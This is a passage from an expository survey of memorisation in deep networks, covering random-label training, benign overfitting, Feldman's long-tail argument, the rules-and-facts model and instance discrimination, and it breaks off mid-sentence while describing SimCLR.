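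Chatterjee saw a similar pattern on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after shuffling a quarter or half of the labels. Examples with correct labels accounted for most of the fall in loss over the first few steps, and corrupted examples accounted for most of the fall afterwards. The evidence is indirect, because which examples count as similar depends on the network's parameters and changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the adding-up argument holds only at the very start of training, while the network still misclassifies most examples.

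Other work supports the general idea. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) derives the slower start with random labels for linear networks, where random labels spread the same total signal over many weak components. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner-layer weights of trained networks used few independent directions with true labels and many more with random ones. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), the gradients also spread into many weak directions while a network memorised corrupted labels, and contracted again once it had fitted them.

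### Early stopping, and exceptions to the order

Early stopping makes use of the delay. Stopping the cat model before step 118 gives a whisker detector that has not fitted any of the ten wrong labels. Training that model for longer would not worsen its predictions on new photographs, because none of them contain the private details. But real networks use the same parameters for many images, so fitting a wrong label can also change predictions for other images.

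Whether fitting random labels reduces a network's accuracy on new data depends on the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually declined as the network learned the automobiles' labels. Large, deep networks did best after they had fitted every random label, so stopping early did not help. This is close to benign overfitting, where a model fits noise and still predicts well. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that this can happen in a simpler type of model with fixed features, but they leave open how it happens in deep networks.

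Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, report that networks can learn wrong answers slightly faster than right ones early in training, which reverses the usual order. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, and gave some training examples wrong answers. Each update used the full batch of training examples, and Liu and Lu argue that the network then makes more progress per example on the smaller, mislabelled group. With small batches, each update contains different mislabelled examples, and the effect weakens or disappears.

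They also report that on MNIST with 5% of labels wrong, the network briefly matched a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. After one epoch, it matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. By epoch 2, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. The epoch 1 result is weak evidence of memorisation. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that misses the true digit 97.14% of the time would match the wrong label by chance in 97.14/9 = 10.8% of cases.

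The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss. Networks on this task typically fit all their training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. They probably memorise the right answers too at first, because they cannot yet extract the rule, and in that case they would learn right answers no sooner than wrong ones. A network learns patterns before noise only if it can pick up the pattern early in training.

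### What the images still contribute

Random labels remove the relationship between images and labels, but the images keep their own regularities. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that networks learn some of these. After training on random labels, the first layer's weights varied along the principal components of small image patches, which are the independent directions in which the patches vary most, such as overall brightness. Their proof of this alignment assumes Gaussian inputs and relies on symmetry. Random labels and random starting weights have no preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same alignment with both real and random labels.

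Training on random labels can help with later tasks. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. It learned the new labels faster than a fresh network did, even after they had rescaled its weights to their original overall size. They produced the same benefit without any labels by computing starting weights for three layers of a small convolutional network directly from the statistics of the images. This raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%, but the gain had shrunk to three points after 1,000 steps.

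With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same kind of pre-training slowed later learning. Many units in the later layers were so specialised that they hardly responded to new images, though this effect was weaker in wider networks. Pre-training also lowered final test accuracy on real labels, whether or not it had sped up learning. But a network that fits random labels perfectly is more than a lookup table, and *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that probes of memorising networks can generalise better than the networks themselves.

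### Same labels, different networks

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) found that, in groups of five networks, those trained on true labels had more similar representations than those trained on one shared set of random labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, summed up a similar comparison as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". The 2018 result was an early reason to doubt that networks that memorise the same random labels would agree about new images. They would agree if, for example, each gave a new image the label of the most similar training image and they all judged similarity in the same way.

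Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested predictions directly. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with random labels, and 20 on images of random pixels. Within each group the networks had the same data and differed only in their starting weights. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and Attri and Guth measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

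disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

If all 20 networks are certain of the same class, both terms are zero. If each network is certain but their choices are spread evenly over the ten classes, the first term is at its maximum and the second is zero. Networks that are all equally unsure don't count as disagreeing.

With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while during training and then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. In further runs with different starting weights, the predictions for a test image spread evenly over the classes. With random pixels, the networks disagreed on test inputs about as much as if each had picked its class independently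 at random. The memorised labels therefore did not determine the networks' predictions on other inputs.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the share of unlabelled test images on which two training runs disagree is a good estimate of their test error. Random labels are the extreme case, since two networks that guess independently among ten classes disagree on 90% of images and are wrong on 90%. The theory behind the estimate requires the networks' average confidence to match their accuracy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that this match can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate would matter most. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks will also agree if they all detect the water behind the ducks rather than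 the ducks themselves.

### Larger random datasets need fewer repetitions

Attri and Guth also measured how often a network must see an example to memorise it. They trained on 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded t95, the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. Each epoch presents every example once, so t95 is also the number of presentations per example. With a constant batch size and learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), the results fitted

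t95 = a + b/n

where n is the number of training examples and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The last two columns below are the values of this formula with b = 75,000.

| Training data | a | t95 for 3,125 examples | t95 for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The fall in t95 as n grows is unsurprising for true labels, because learning from one picture of a cat helps the network classify others. A random label gives no information about any other label. If the network stored each one separately, t95 would not depend on n, and if the examples competed for the network's capacity, t95 would rise. Arpit and colleagues found a rise in fully connected networks trained on MNIST with some of the images replaced by noise.

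Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b. This can be read as a fixed number of presentations per example plus a start-up phase of roughly 75,000 presentations, or about 700 updates with the batches of 108 that Attri and Guth used. With a small dataset, the network needs more passes through the data to complete those updates. It may need this phase to move away from its random starting weights, whatever the data are, but Attri and Guth did not identify a mechanism. When they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to n, the advantage of larger datasets remained for random labels but disappeared for random pixels at the larger sizes.

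The study is small. It used one simple type of network and one source of images, and ran each configuration once. All the reported experiments together took 15.4 hours on one graphics processor. Attri and Guth stress that a curve with two constants, fitted to at most five points, only describes those points.

### From random labels to ordinary training

Random-label experiments show that a network has enough capacity to memorise its training set and that gradient descent can find weights that do so. This rules out explanations of generalisation that depend on the network being unable to memorise. The experiments cannot show that a network fits real data in the same way, and the differences that Arpit and colleagues found suggest that it mostly does not.

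Random labels are also an imperfect model of real labelling errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes new labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) collected from paid online workers. The workers' mistakes followed different patterns from artificial noise and posed new difficulties for training methods. The cat model may partly explain these difficulties. If people tend to mistake one breed of cat for a dog, their errors share a pattern, so the gradients from those errors add up too. A network could then learn the mistake as early as it learns a correct rule, and early stopping would not remove it.

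In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ImageNet's true labels and also gave every image a random label. A single added layer was trained to predict these random labels from the classifier's representation, without influencing the classifier. By the end of training, the layer got about 70% of them right, while a layer trained on the representation of an untrained network failed to fit them. The classifier had therefore come to represent training images in enough individual detail to tell many of them apart, though this does not show that it used the detail to classify them. Adding a penalty that removed the detail raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, but the same penalty made a different network perform worse on CIFAR-100.

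## Does memorising training examples harm predictions on new ones?

Becker and colleagues used a penalty to remove individual detail from a representation, which improved results on ImageNet but worsened them on CIFAR-100. We would expect mixed results if the effect of memorising depends on what the model memorises. A model has to store a wrong label, the only penguin in a collection and the name of a capital city one by one. Storing the wrong label is useless, but storing the penguin helps with later penguins, and a user may want to know the capital. The effect also depends on whether the model can store an example without disturbing its other predictions.

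### Why test error can fall a second time

The degree-nine polynomial had ten coefficients for ten measurements, so only one such curve went through all the points, and it swung wildly. This is the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches this threshold and falls again beyond it.

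In linear regression with more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and whether this harms predictions on new examples depends on which setting the training method finds. Small weights amplify noise less, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the minimum-norm solution, which is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

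Suppose we have n = 100 examples, each with p independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. Only one input affects the label, with a true weight of 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. Standard formulas give the expected error on new data beyond the unavoidable noise. Noise in the training labels adds p/(n − p − 1) to this error below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. Above the threshold, the fit also loses a share 1 − n/p of the true signal.

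| Inputs (p) | Error from fitted noise | Error from lost signal | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The noise error peaks near 100 inputs and then falls almost to zero, although every model from 110 inputs upwards fits all the noise. But with 10,000 equally variable inputs, the model also loses almost all the signal. Many inputs happen to correlate with the label in a sample of 100, and the minimum-norm fit gives the relevant input only about 1% of the weight it should have. A model that always predicted zero would have the same excess error, 1.00. So a second descent doesn't by itself mean that the large model predicts well, and in this example the smallest model is the best.

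Liu and Lu trained neural networks on modular addition with some wrong answers in the training data. Once networks were large enough to fit every example, larger ones predicted new sums more accurately. With stronger regularisation (penalties such as weight decay), networks could no longer fit every example, and they often gave the true answer where the recorded one was wrong.

### When fitted noise does no damage

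The minimum-norm fit keeps the signal only if the relevant input varies much more than the others. If we lower the variance of the other 9,999 inputs from 1 to 0.0001, the relevant input gets a weight of 0.99, and the total excess error falls from 1.00 to 0.02. The model still fits every noisy label exactly.

The model now fits the noise using the 9,999 weak inputs. On a training example, their small contributions add up to exactly the error in that example's label. On a new example, these inputs take unrelated values, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance about a tenth the size of the original noise. The cat model with a private weight for each photograph was an extreme case, because its private details never occurred in new photographs.

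Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in general, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They describe the inputs by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ... along uncorrelated directions, and define two "effective ranks" for the directions that remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If m remaining directions all have the same variance, both numbers equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the first k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Directions up to k* are strong enough for the model to learn individually, and the rest serve as storage for noise. Up to constant factors, the expected error from noise of variance σ² is

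σ² × ( k*/n + n/R_k* )

provided that k* is well below n. If it isn't, the error from noise stays above a fixed fraction of σ², however much data there is. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* weights from n examples, and the second is what leaks out of storage. Keeping the signal also requires r₀ to be small compared with n, which means that the total variance must not be too large relative to the strongest direction.

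In the example, k* is 1 and the formula gives 1/100 + 100/9,999 = 0.02, which matches the direct calculation. The table shows what happens when either condition fails.

| Weak inputs | Variance of each | r₀ (should be far below 100) | R of the weak inputs (should be far above 100) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 2 | 9,999 | 0.02 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 10,000 | 9,999 | 1.00 |
| 109 | 0.0001 | 1 | 109 | 11 |

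Real data could meet these conditions in more than one way. If the data have infinitely many directions, and the fixed variance of the kth direction falls as a power of k, possibly with a logarithmic correction, overfitting is benign only when the variances fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Bartlett and colleagues regard that case as unusual. Data would more commonly meet the conditions by having a few important directions plus a little independent noise in each of very many others. The number of directions must then grow faster than the number of examples, n, and the total variance of the added noise must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If the added noise is too faint, the data's own minor directions have more variance than the noise and absorb the label noise, but they are too few to dilute it.

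It is uncertain how far this applies to deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that the independent components their theory assumes are absent even in these networks. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the results on benign overfitting in networks need data with far more dimensions than examples, whereas a fixed dimension is often more realistic. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that non-Gaussian data can also change whether overfitting harms predictions, at least for fits that minimise the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squared weights.

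For classification, *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) analyses the same two effects as "survival" of the signal and "contamination" by noise. Only the sign of the output matters, so a model can still classify well when the signal shrinks, as long as the contamination shrinks more.

### When there is too little room for the noise

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a case in which extra directions in the representation made predictions much worse. They froze networks already trained on ImageNet and trained linear probes on the networks' representations of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of which had a randomly chosen wrong label. The probe could use either the whole representation or only its first few principal components, the directions in which the representation varies most. The table shows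 accuracy on correctly labelled test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

| Network | Size of representation | Whole representation | Best number of components | With clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 64.0% | 76.7% (about 40) | 82.6% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 60.4% | 73.2% (about 60) | 80.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 49.0% | 85.0% (about 60) | 88.8% |

For all three networks, the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the measured differences between the class averages. The remaining directions were therefore of little use on this task except for fitting wrong labels. Restricting the probe to the same number of random directions also helped, but less (27 points instead of 36 for EfficientNet-B0), so part of the benefit came from having fewer directions.

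Benign overfitting, in which low-variance directions can absorb noise with little harm, requires many more directions than examples. The probes had at most 1,280 directions for 5,000 examples, so this apparently opposite result doesn't contradict the theory. They were on the side of the test-error peak where a larger representation can increase error, which may partly explain why EfficientNet-B0 lost the most. The theory applies only loosely here, because it covers unpenalised regression, whereas Wang and Zhang used a classification loss with ten classes and a mild weight penalty.

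The extra directions also did much less harm once Wang and Zhang tuned the penalty. In a second experiment with 4,000 training images and 1,000 clean validation images, a well-chosen penalty on the whole representation gave 85.9% for EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise, slightly better than choosing the number of components (84.1%). The same was true for every network and noise level they tried. On CIFAR-100, using fewer components did not help at 20% noise and added less than five points even at 80%. The pattern also did not appear in the one test where the network itself trained on the noisy labels. So the harm depends on the penalty and the task as well as the number of directions.

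The theory of benign overfitting doesn't show that fitting noise improves predictions. Farné and colleagues stress that some regularisation can still lower test error, and Feldman notes that, in the problems these theories study, methods that don't fit every example do at least as well. The theory therefore explains why memorising may be tolerable, but not why the most accurate networks memorise so much.

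### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Feldman's explanation is that real data have a long tail. Each class is a mixture of subgroups, such as penguins photographed from behind, and many subgroups are so rare that a dataset contains one member or none. Feldman assumes that a learner cannot work out a subgroup's label from the other subgroups, so it needs at least one example. If it has exactly one and does not memorise the label, it will probably get the whole subgroup wrong.

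The learner must choose whether to memorise an example without knowing how common its subgroup is. Suppose 50,000 pictures come from a source with 1,000 uncommon kinds of bird, each making up one in 50,000 pictures, and a million extremely rare kinds, each making up one in 50 million. The remaining pictures show common birds.

| | Uncommon kinds | Freak kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
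| Chance that a kind appears exactly once | 37% | 0.1% |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | 368 | 999 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising them | 0.74 points | 0.002 points |

Nearly three quarters of the pictures that are the only example of their subgroup barely help predictions on new pictures. The learner can't distinguish these from the useful ones, so it can gain the 0.74 points only by memorising all 1,367. Memorising the unhelpful ones does no harm in this model, because each label affects only its own subgroup.

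Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound for any learning algorithm. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the n examples. If α is a subgroup's frequency, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

For the birds, τ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. Getting all of those wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets a tenth of them right anyway, so the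 increase is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If the recorded label of an example seen only once is still more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should memorise it, although the benefit shrinks as the labels become less reliable. But if a picture of a common kind of bird has the wrong label, the learner can infer the correct one from the other pictures, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

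The argument is weaker where its assumptions fail. If a network can recognise a penguin from what it learned about other birds, it doesn't need to memorise the penguin. If no subgroups have a frequency near one in n, then τ is negligible. The argument also requires that learning one penguin changes the prediction for other penguins. Feldman calls this coupling and shows that it holds for some simpler methods, such as linear classifiers with sufficiently distinct subgroups, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks.

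### What happened when memorised examples were removed

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with their estimated memorisation scores. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised examples therefore improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though they included mislabelled pictures and outliers.

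The difference of 0.8 points is modest, and it doesn't show whether each memorised example helps with its own rare subgroup, as the theory predicts. To test that, Feldman and Zhang calculated the influence of each training image on each test image, which is the change in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included rather than left out. The memorisation score uses the same comparison but measures accuracy on the training image itself.

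Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
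| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Removing all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed. The benefit of memorising the removed images was therefore almost entirely limited to the 888 affected test images, as Feldman's model describes.

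Part of this benefit comes from how the dataset was collected. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. These pairs provide little evidence about how memorisation affects predictions on rare kinds of object. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs.

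Methods that prevent memorisation give further, less direct evidence. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Private training adds noise, which may cause some of this loss. However, the private models' errors were mostly on atypical examples, and other studies found larger losses for groups with less data.

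### How much does a model have to memorise?

A model may be unable to learn what it needs from the lone penguin without also retaining other details of the photograph. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved that such retention is unavoidable for some simple problems, in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They count the bits of information that a trained model contains about its training examples and subtract the bits that describe the source of those examples. The remainder, called excess memorisation, is information about only those particular examples.

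In one of their problems, the learner must distinguish members of a group from background examples. Each example is a list of d numbers. Background examples are pure Gaussian noise, while members of the group are mostly noise with every number shifted slightly towards a hidden pattern. The shift is just large enough for a learner to recognise the group from a single member.

A new member therefore resembles an old one only through a weak tendency spread over all d numbers. The learner can't tell which parts of the old example reflect the pattern and which are noise, so it must keep a lot of both to retain any useful information about the new one. The proof makes this precise with a strong data processing inequality, which limits how much of the information about one variable can carry over to another that is only loosely related to it. For n members of the group, any learner that does clearly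 better than guessing must memorise at least on the order of d/n excess bits.

With 10,000 numbers per example, the minimum memorisation required is on the order of 10,000 bits for one example and 100 bits for 100 examples, ignoring constant factors. Simple learning algorithms come close to this minimum when n is below about √d. In another problem, all members of the group share exact values at a few hidden positions, and the minimum falls much faster, roughly as d/4ⁿ, because a few examples are enough to show which positions always agree. Feldman and colleagues also extended the result to mixtures of groups, where the groups with the fewest examples require the most memorisation. More data reduces the need to memorise, but a long-tailed source always has some groups with very few examples.

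Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*. They respond to an earlier proof that, in certain problems, every accurate learner must memorise much of its data. Memorising there means that someone who sees the trained model and a pair of examples can tell which one was in the training set. The proof relied on models whose number of parameters grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples.

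Sefidgaran and colleagues compress a model's parameters into a much shorter list by multiplying them by a random matrix, then round the result and project it back to the original size. The training examples can no longer be identified from this coarser model, but they prove that its generalisation error is comparable to the original's. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation in stochastic convex optimisation, a class of problems in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Training a deep network is generally not a convex problem.

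"Generalisation error" here means the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. A model that does equally badly on both has a generalisation error of zero, so a guarantee about this gap doesn't contradict Feldman's results, which concern accuracy on new data. The guarantee shows that one can remove the traces of individual examples without widening the gap. Removing them may still make a learner less accurate if it has to recognise rare groups.

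### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In the research described so far, memorising matters only for its effect on new examples, but people also want models to recall particular things they were trained on. English verbs have a rule (jump, jumped) and exceptions (go, went), and a model that applied the rule everywhere would be wrong about "go". *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests that memorising exceptions can even help preserve the rule, because the model doesn't have to change the rule to fit them.

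Farné and colleagues study this in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each of n training inputs is a list of d random Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε its label follows a rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. With probability ε the label is a "fact", a random choice between +1 and −1. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts. One then measures two errors:

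- the share of new inputs on which the model gets the rule wrong;
- the share of the training facts that the model fails to recall.

For the learner, this is the same as ordinary label noise that flips a share ε/2 of the labels. The noisy labels count as facts only under the second measurement.

A linear classifier can't do both tasks well. If it learned the rule perfectly it would get half the facts wrong, because the facts have nothing to do with the rule. Farné and colleagues therefore turn to kernel regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to all the training inputs. Their results depend on the similarity function only through two numbers, so we can use a simple one:

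similarity = aρ + bρ²

Here ρ measures the overlap between two inputs. It is 1 for an input and itself, and close to zero for two unrelated inputs, typically about 0.02 if d is 3,000. Squaring 0.02 gives 0.0004, which is negligible. The first term lets training examples influence predictions for new inputs, so it can learn the rule. The second term has almost no effect except on the prediction for the training example itself, so it can memorise that example with little effect on predictions for new inputs, much like the many weak inputs in benign overfitting.

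This also shows why regularisation pulls the two tasks apart. Training adds a penalty of strength λ on the weights. On new inputs, only the sum b + λ matters, because private storage and the penalty both stop facts from distorting the rule. On the training facts they have opposite effects, since private storage keeps whatever the rule doesn't explain and the penalty leaves it unfitted. With the squared loss, the rule is learned best when

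b + λ = a × [ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ]

For a = 1 and 10% facts, the right-hand side is 0.94.

| Private storage b | Penalty λ that is best for the rule | Accuracy on the rule | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear model) | 0.94 | Best achievable with this method | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Best achievable with this method | Incomplete |
| 0.94 | Almost 0 | Best achievable with this method | Perfect |
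| 2 | Almost 0 | Worse | Perfect |

A single predictor can therefore do both tasks as well as this method allows, but only if its private storage matches the amount of arbitrary material in the data. If half the labels are facts, b would have to be 5.3. With the hinge loss, another common loss for classification, the best settings for the two tasks are close but never the same.

Kernel methods also fall short of the best possible accuracy on the rule. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best possible method gets 20.1% of new inputs wrong. The error is at least 20.8% for kernel regression with the squared loss, and 20.3% for one kernel with the hinge loss when its penalty is chosen for the rule alone. The relative gap widens with more data. Quadrupling a large dataset halves the error of kernel regression with the squared loss, whatever the kernel or penalty, but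 cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any neural network can learn the rule at the faster rate and also memorise the facts.

### What learned representations changed

Kernel regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a deep network learns its own. Farné and colleagues compared the two on the kind of CIFAR-10 task that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used, in which cat and dog images follow the rule and randomly labelled automobile images are the facts. Kernel regression showed a similar trade-off, though the two numbers a and b no longer fully determined the result.

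They trained convolutional networks without any penalty on 6,144 images, including 1,228 of automobiles. They then froze each network's representation and refitted only the last layer, with penalties from zero upwards. For each network, they identified which penalty gave the fewest errors on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

| Representation | Recall of automobile labels at the penalty best for cats and dogs |
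|---|---|
| Two layers, random weights | A substantial share forgotten |
| Two layers, trained | Better, but incomplete |
| Four layers, trained | Perfect |

The four-layer network was also more accurate on new cats and dogs, so its recall did not come with a worse rule for telling them apart. Its representation had only 432 numbers per image, compared with 14,204 for the two-layer networks. When Farné and colleagues left the four-layer network's weights random, those 432 numbers were too few to fit all the random labels, even with no penalty. Training must have arranged the representation so that a weighted sum could read out both the rule and the individual labels. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorisation takes place in the representation, not the last layer.

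The experiment used one fixed set of images and labels, with five training runs per network. The networks differed in more than depth, so the experiment can't show why the four-layer network did better. When Farné and colleagues instead applied the penalty throughout training, they saw the same tendency, but some of those runs ended before the loss had settled.

### Wrong labels, rare cases and facts

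Memorising wrong labels on common kinds of example is at best harmless. For it to be harmless, the model must have far more capacity than it needs to fit the noise, or a representation that keeps the noise from affecting other predictions. Otherwise a penalty or early stopping is safer, as Wang and Zhang's probes illustrate. Memorising rare but correct cases improves predictions, and suppressing it reduces accuracy most for the groups with the fewest examples. Models also have to memorise facts, because recalling them is part of the task. Choosing a penalty only by accuracy on new examples can erase facts without any visible loss on the test set.

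A learning algorithm often can't distinguish these cases, because a wrong label, a lone penguin and an arbitrary fact can all look the same in the training data. The people training the model may have additional information about the data. They have good reason to discourage memorisation if they know the labels are unreliable but the categories are well covered, and much less reason if the labels are accurate and many kinds of example are rare.

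## How can treating every example as its own class produce general features?

Instance discrimination numbers the training images from 1 to N and trains an encoder, with a classifier on top, to output the number of the image it receives. Each image has its own number, which is unrelated to what the image shows. To learn an arbitrary label, a network has to store something about that single example, so the task looks solvable only by memorising.

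Yet the resulting features are useful for other tasks. Balestriero (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET*, trained a 101-layer convolutional network in this way on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. A linear probe on the frozen encoder then classified 71.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes.

Treating every example as its own class differs from random labelling in two ways. First, the network hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice, because it trains on views, which are randomly cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the images. A network that recognised image 417 by the exact value of one pixel would fail on the next view, so it has to rely on properties that survive these changes. Second, the network never has to give the same answer for a frog and a truck, as it would with random labels in ten classes. It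 only has to tell images apart, and ordinary properties such as shape and texture help with that.

### From surrogate classes to contrastive learning

In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues cut 32-by-32-pixel patches from unlabelled photographs, choosing places with strong edges. They made 100 or 150 views of each patch by shifting, scaling and rotating it and changing its colour and contrast. Each patch and its views formed a "surrogate class", and a convolutional network learned to tell up to 16,000 of these classes apart.

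For one view of image i, the loss is

L = −ln [ exp(wᵢ·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z) ]

Here z is the encoder's output for the view, also called its embedding, and wⱼ is the prototype of image j, a learned list of weights as long as z. The product wⱼ·z multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, so it is large when they point in the same direction. The sum runs over all N images. The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct image, and the loss is zero if that probability is 1. This is the parametric form of instance discrimination, because the prototypes are parameters of the model.

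Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed that this loss, averaged over views, splits into two parts. The first is the loss for classifying each image's average embedding, which keeps different images apart. The second is never negative and is zero when all views of an image receive the same scores, so it penalises responses to anything the transformations change.

They then discarded the prototypes and trained a linear classifier on the features. Their largest network reached 74.2% accuracy on STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset with few labels. The best earlier method that learned features without labels had reached 64.5%, and the best that learned them from labels had reached 70.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has many more labels, their method reached 84.3%, compared with 92.0% for the best supervised method.

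With a small network, adding surrogate classes raised accuracy until there were about 8,000, after which accuracy levelled off or fell. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that a larger sample contains more nearly identical patches, which the network cannot tell apart however long it trains. Merging similar patches into groups raised the small network's accuracy on STL-10 from 67.1% to 69.5%.

The parametric loss also needs one prototype per image, which takes a lot of memory for large datasets. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) replaces the learned prototypes with a memory bank that stores one vector per image. The vectors start out random, and each time an image comes up in training, the encoder's new output for it replaces the stored vector. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019), which uses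 the same method, gives the bank's size for ImageNet's 1.2 million images as about 600 megabytes, with 128 numbers per image.

SimCLR and MoCo, two influential methods from around 2020, compare views with each other directly, which is known as contrastive learning. Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020), in *Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the SimCLR procedure. It takes a batch of images, makes two views of each, and encodes them all. A small extra network, the projection head, turns each representation into a shorter embedding, which the method rescales to length 1. The loss for image i is then

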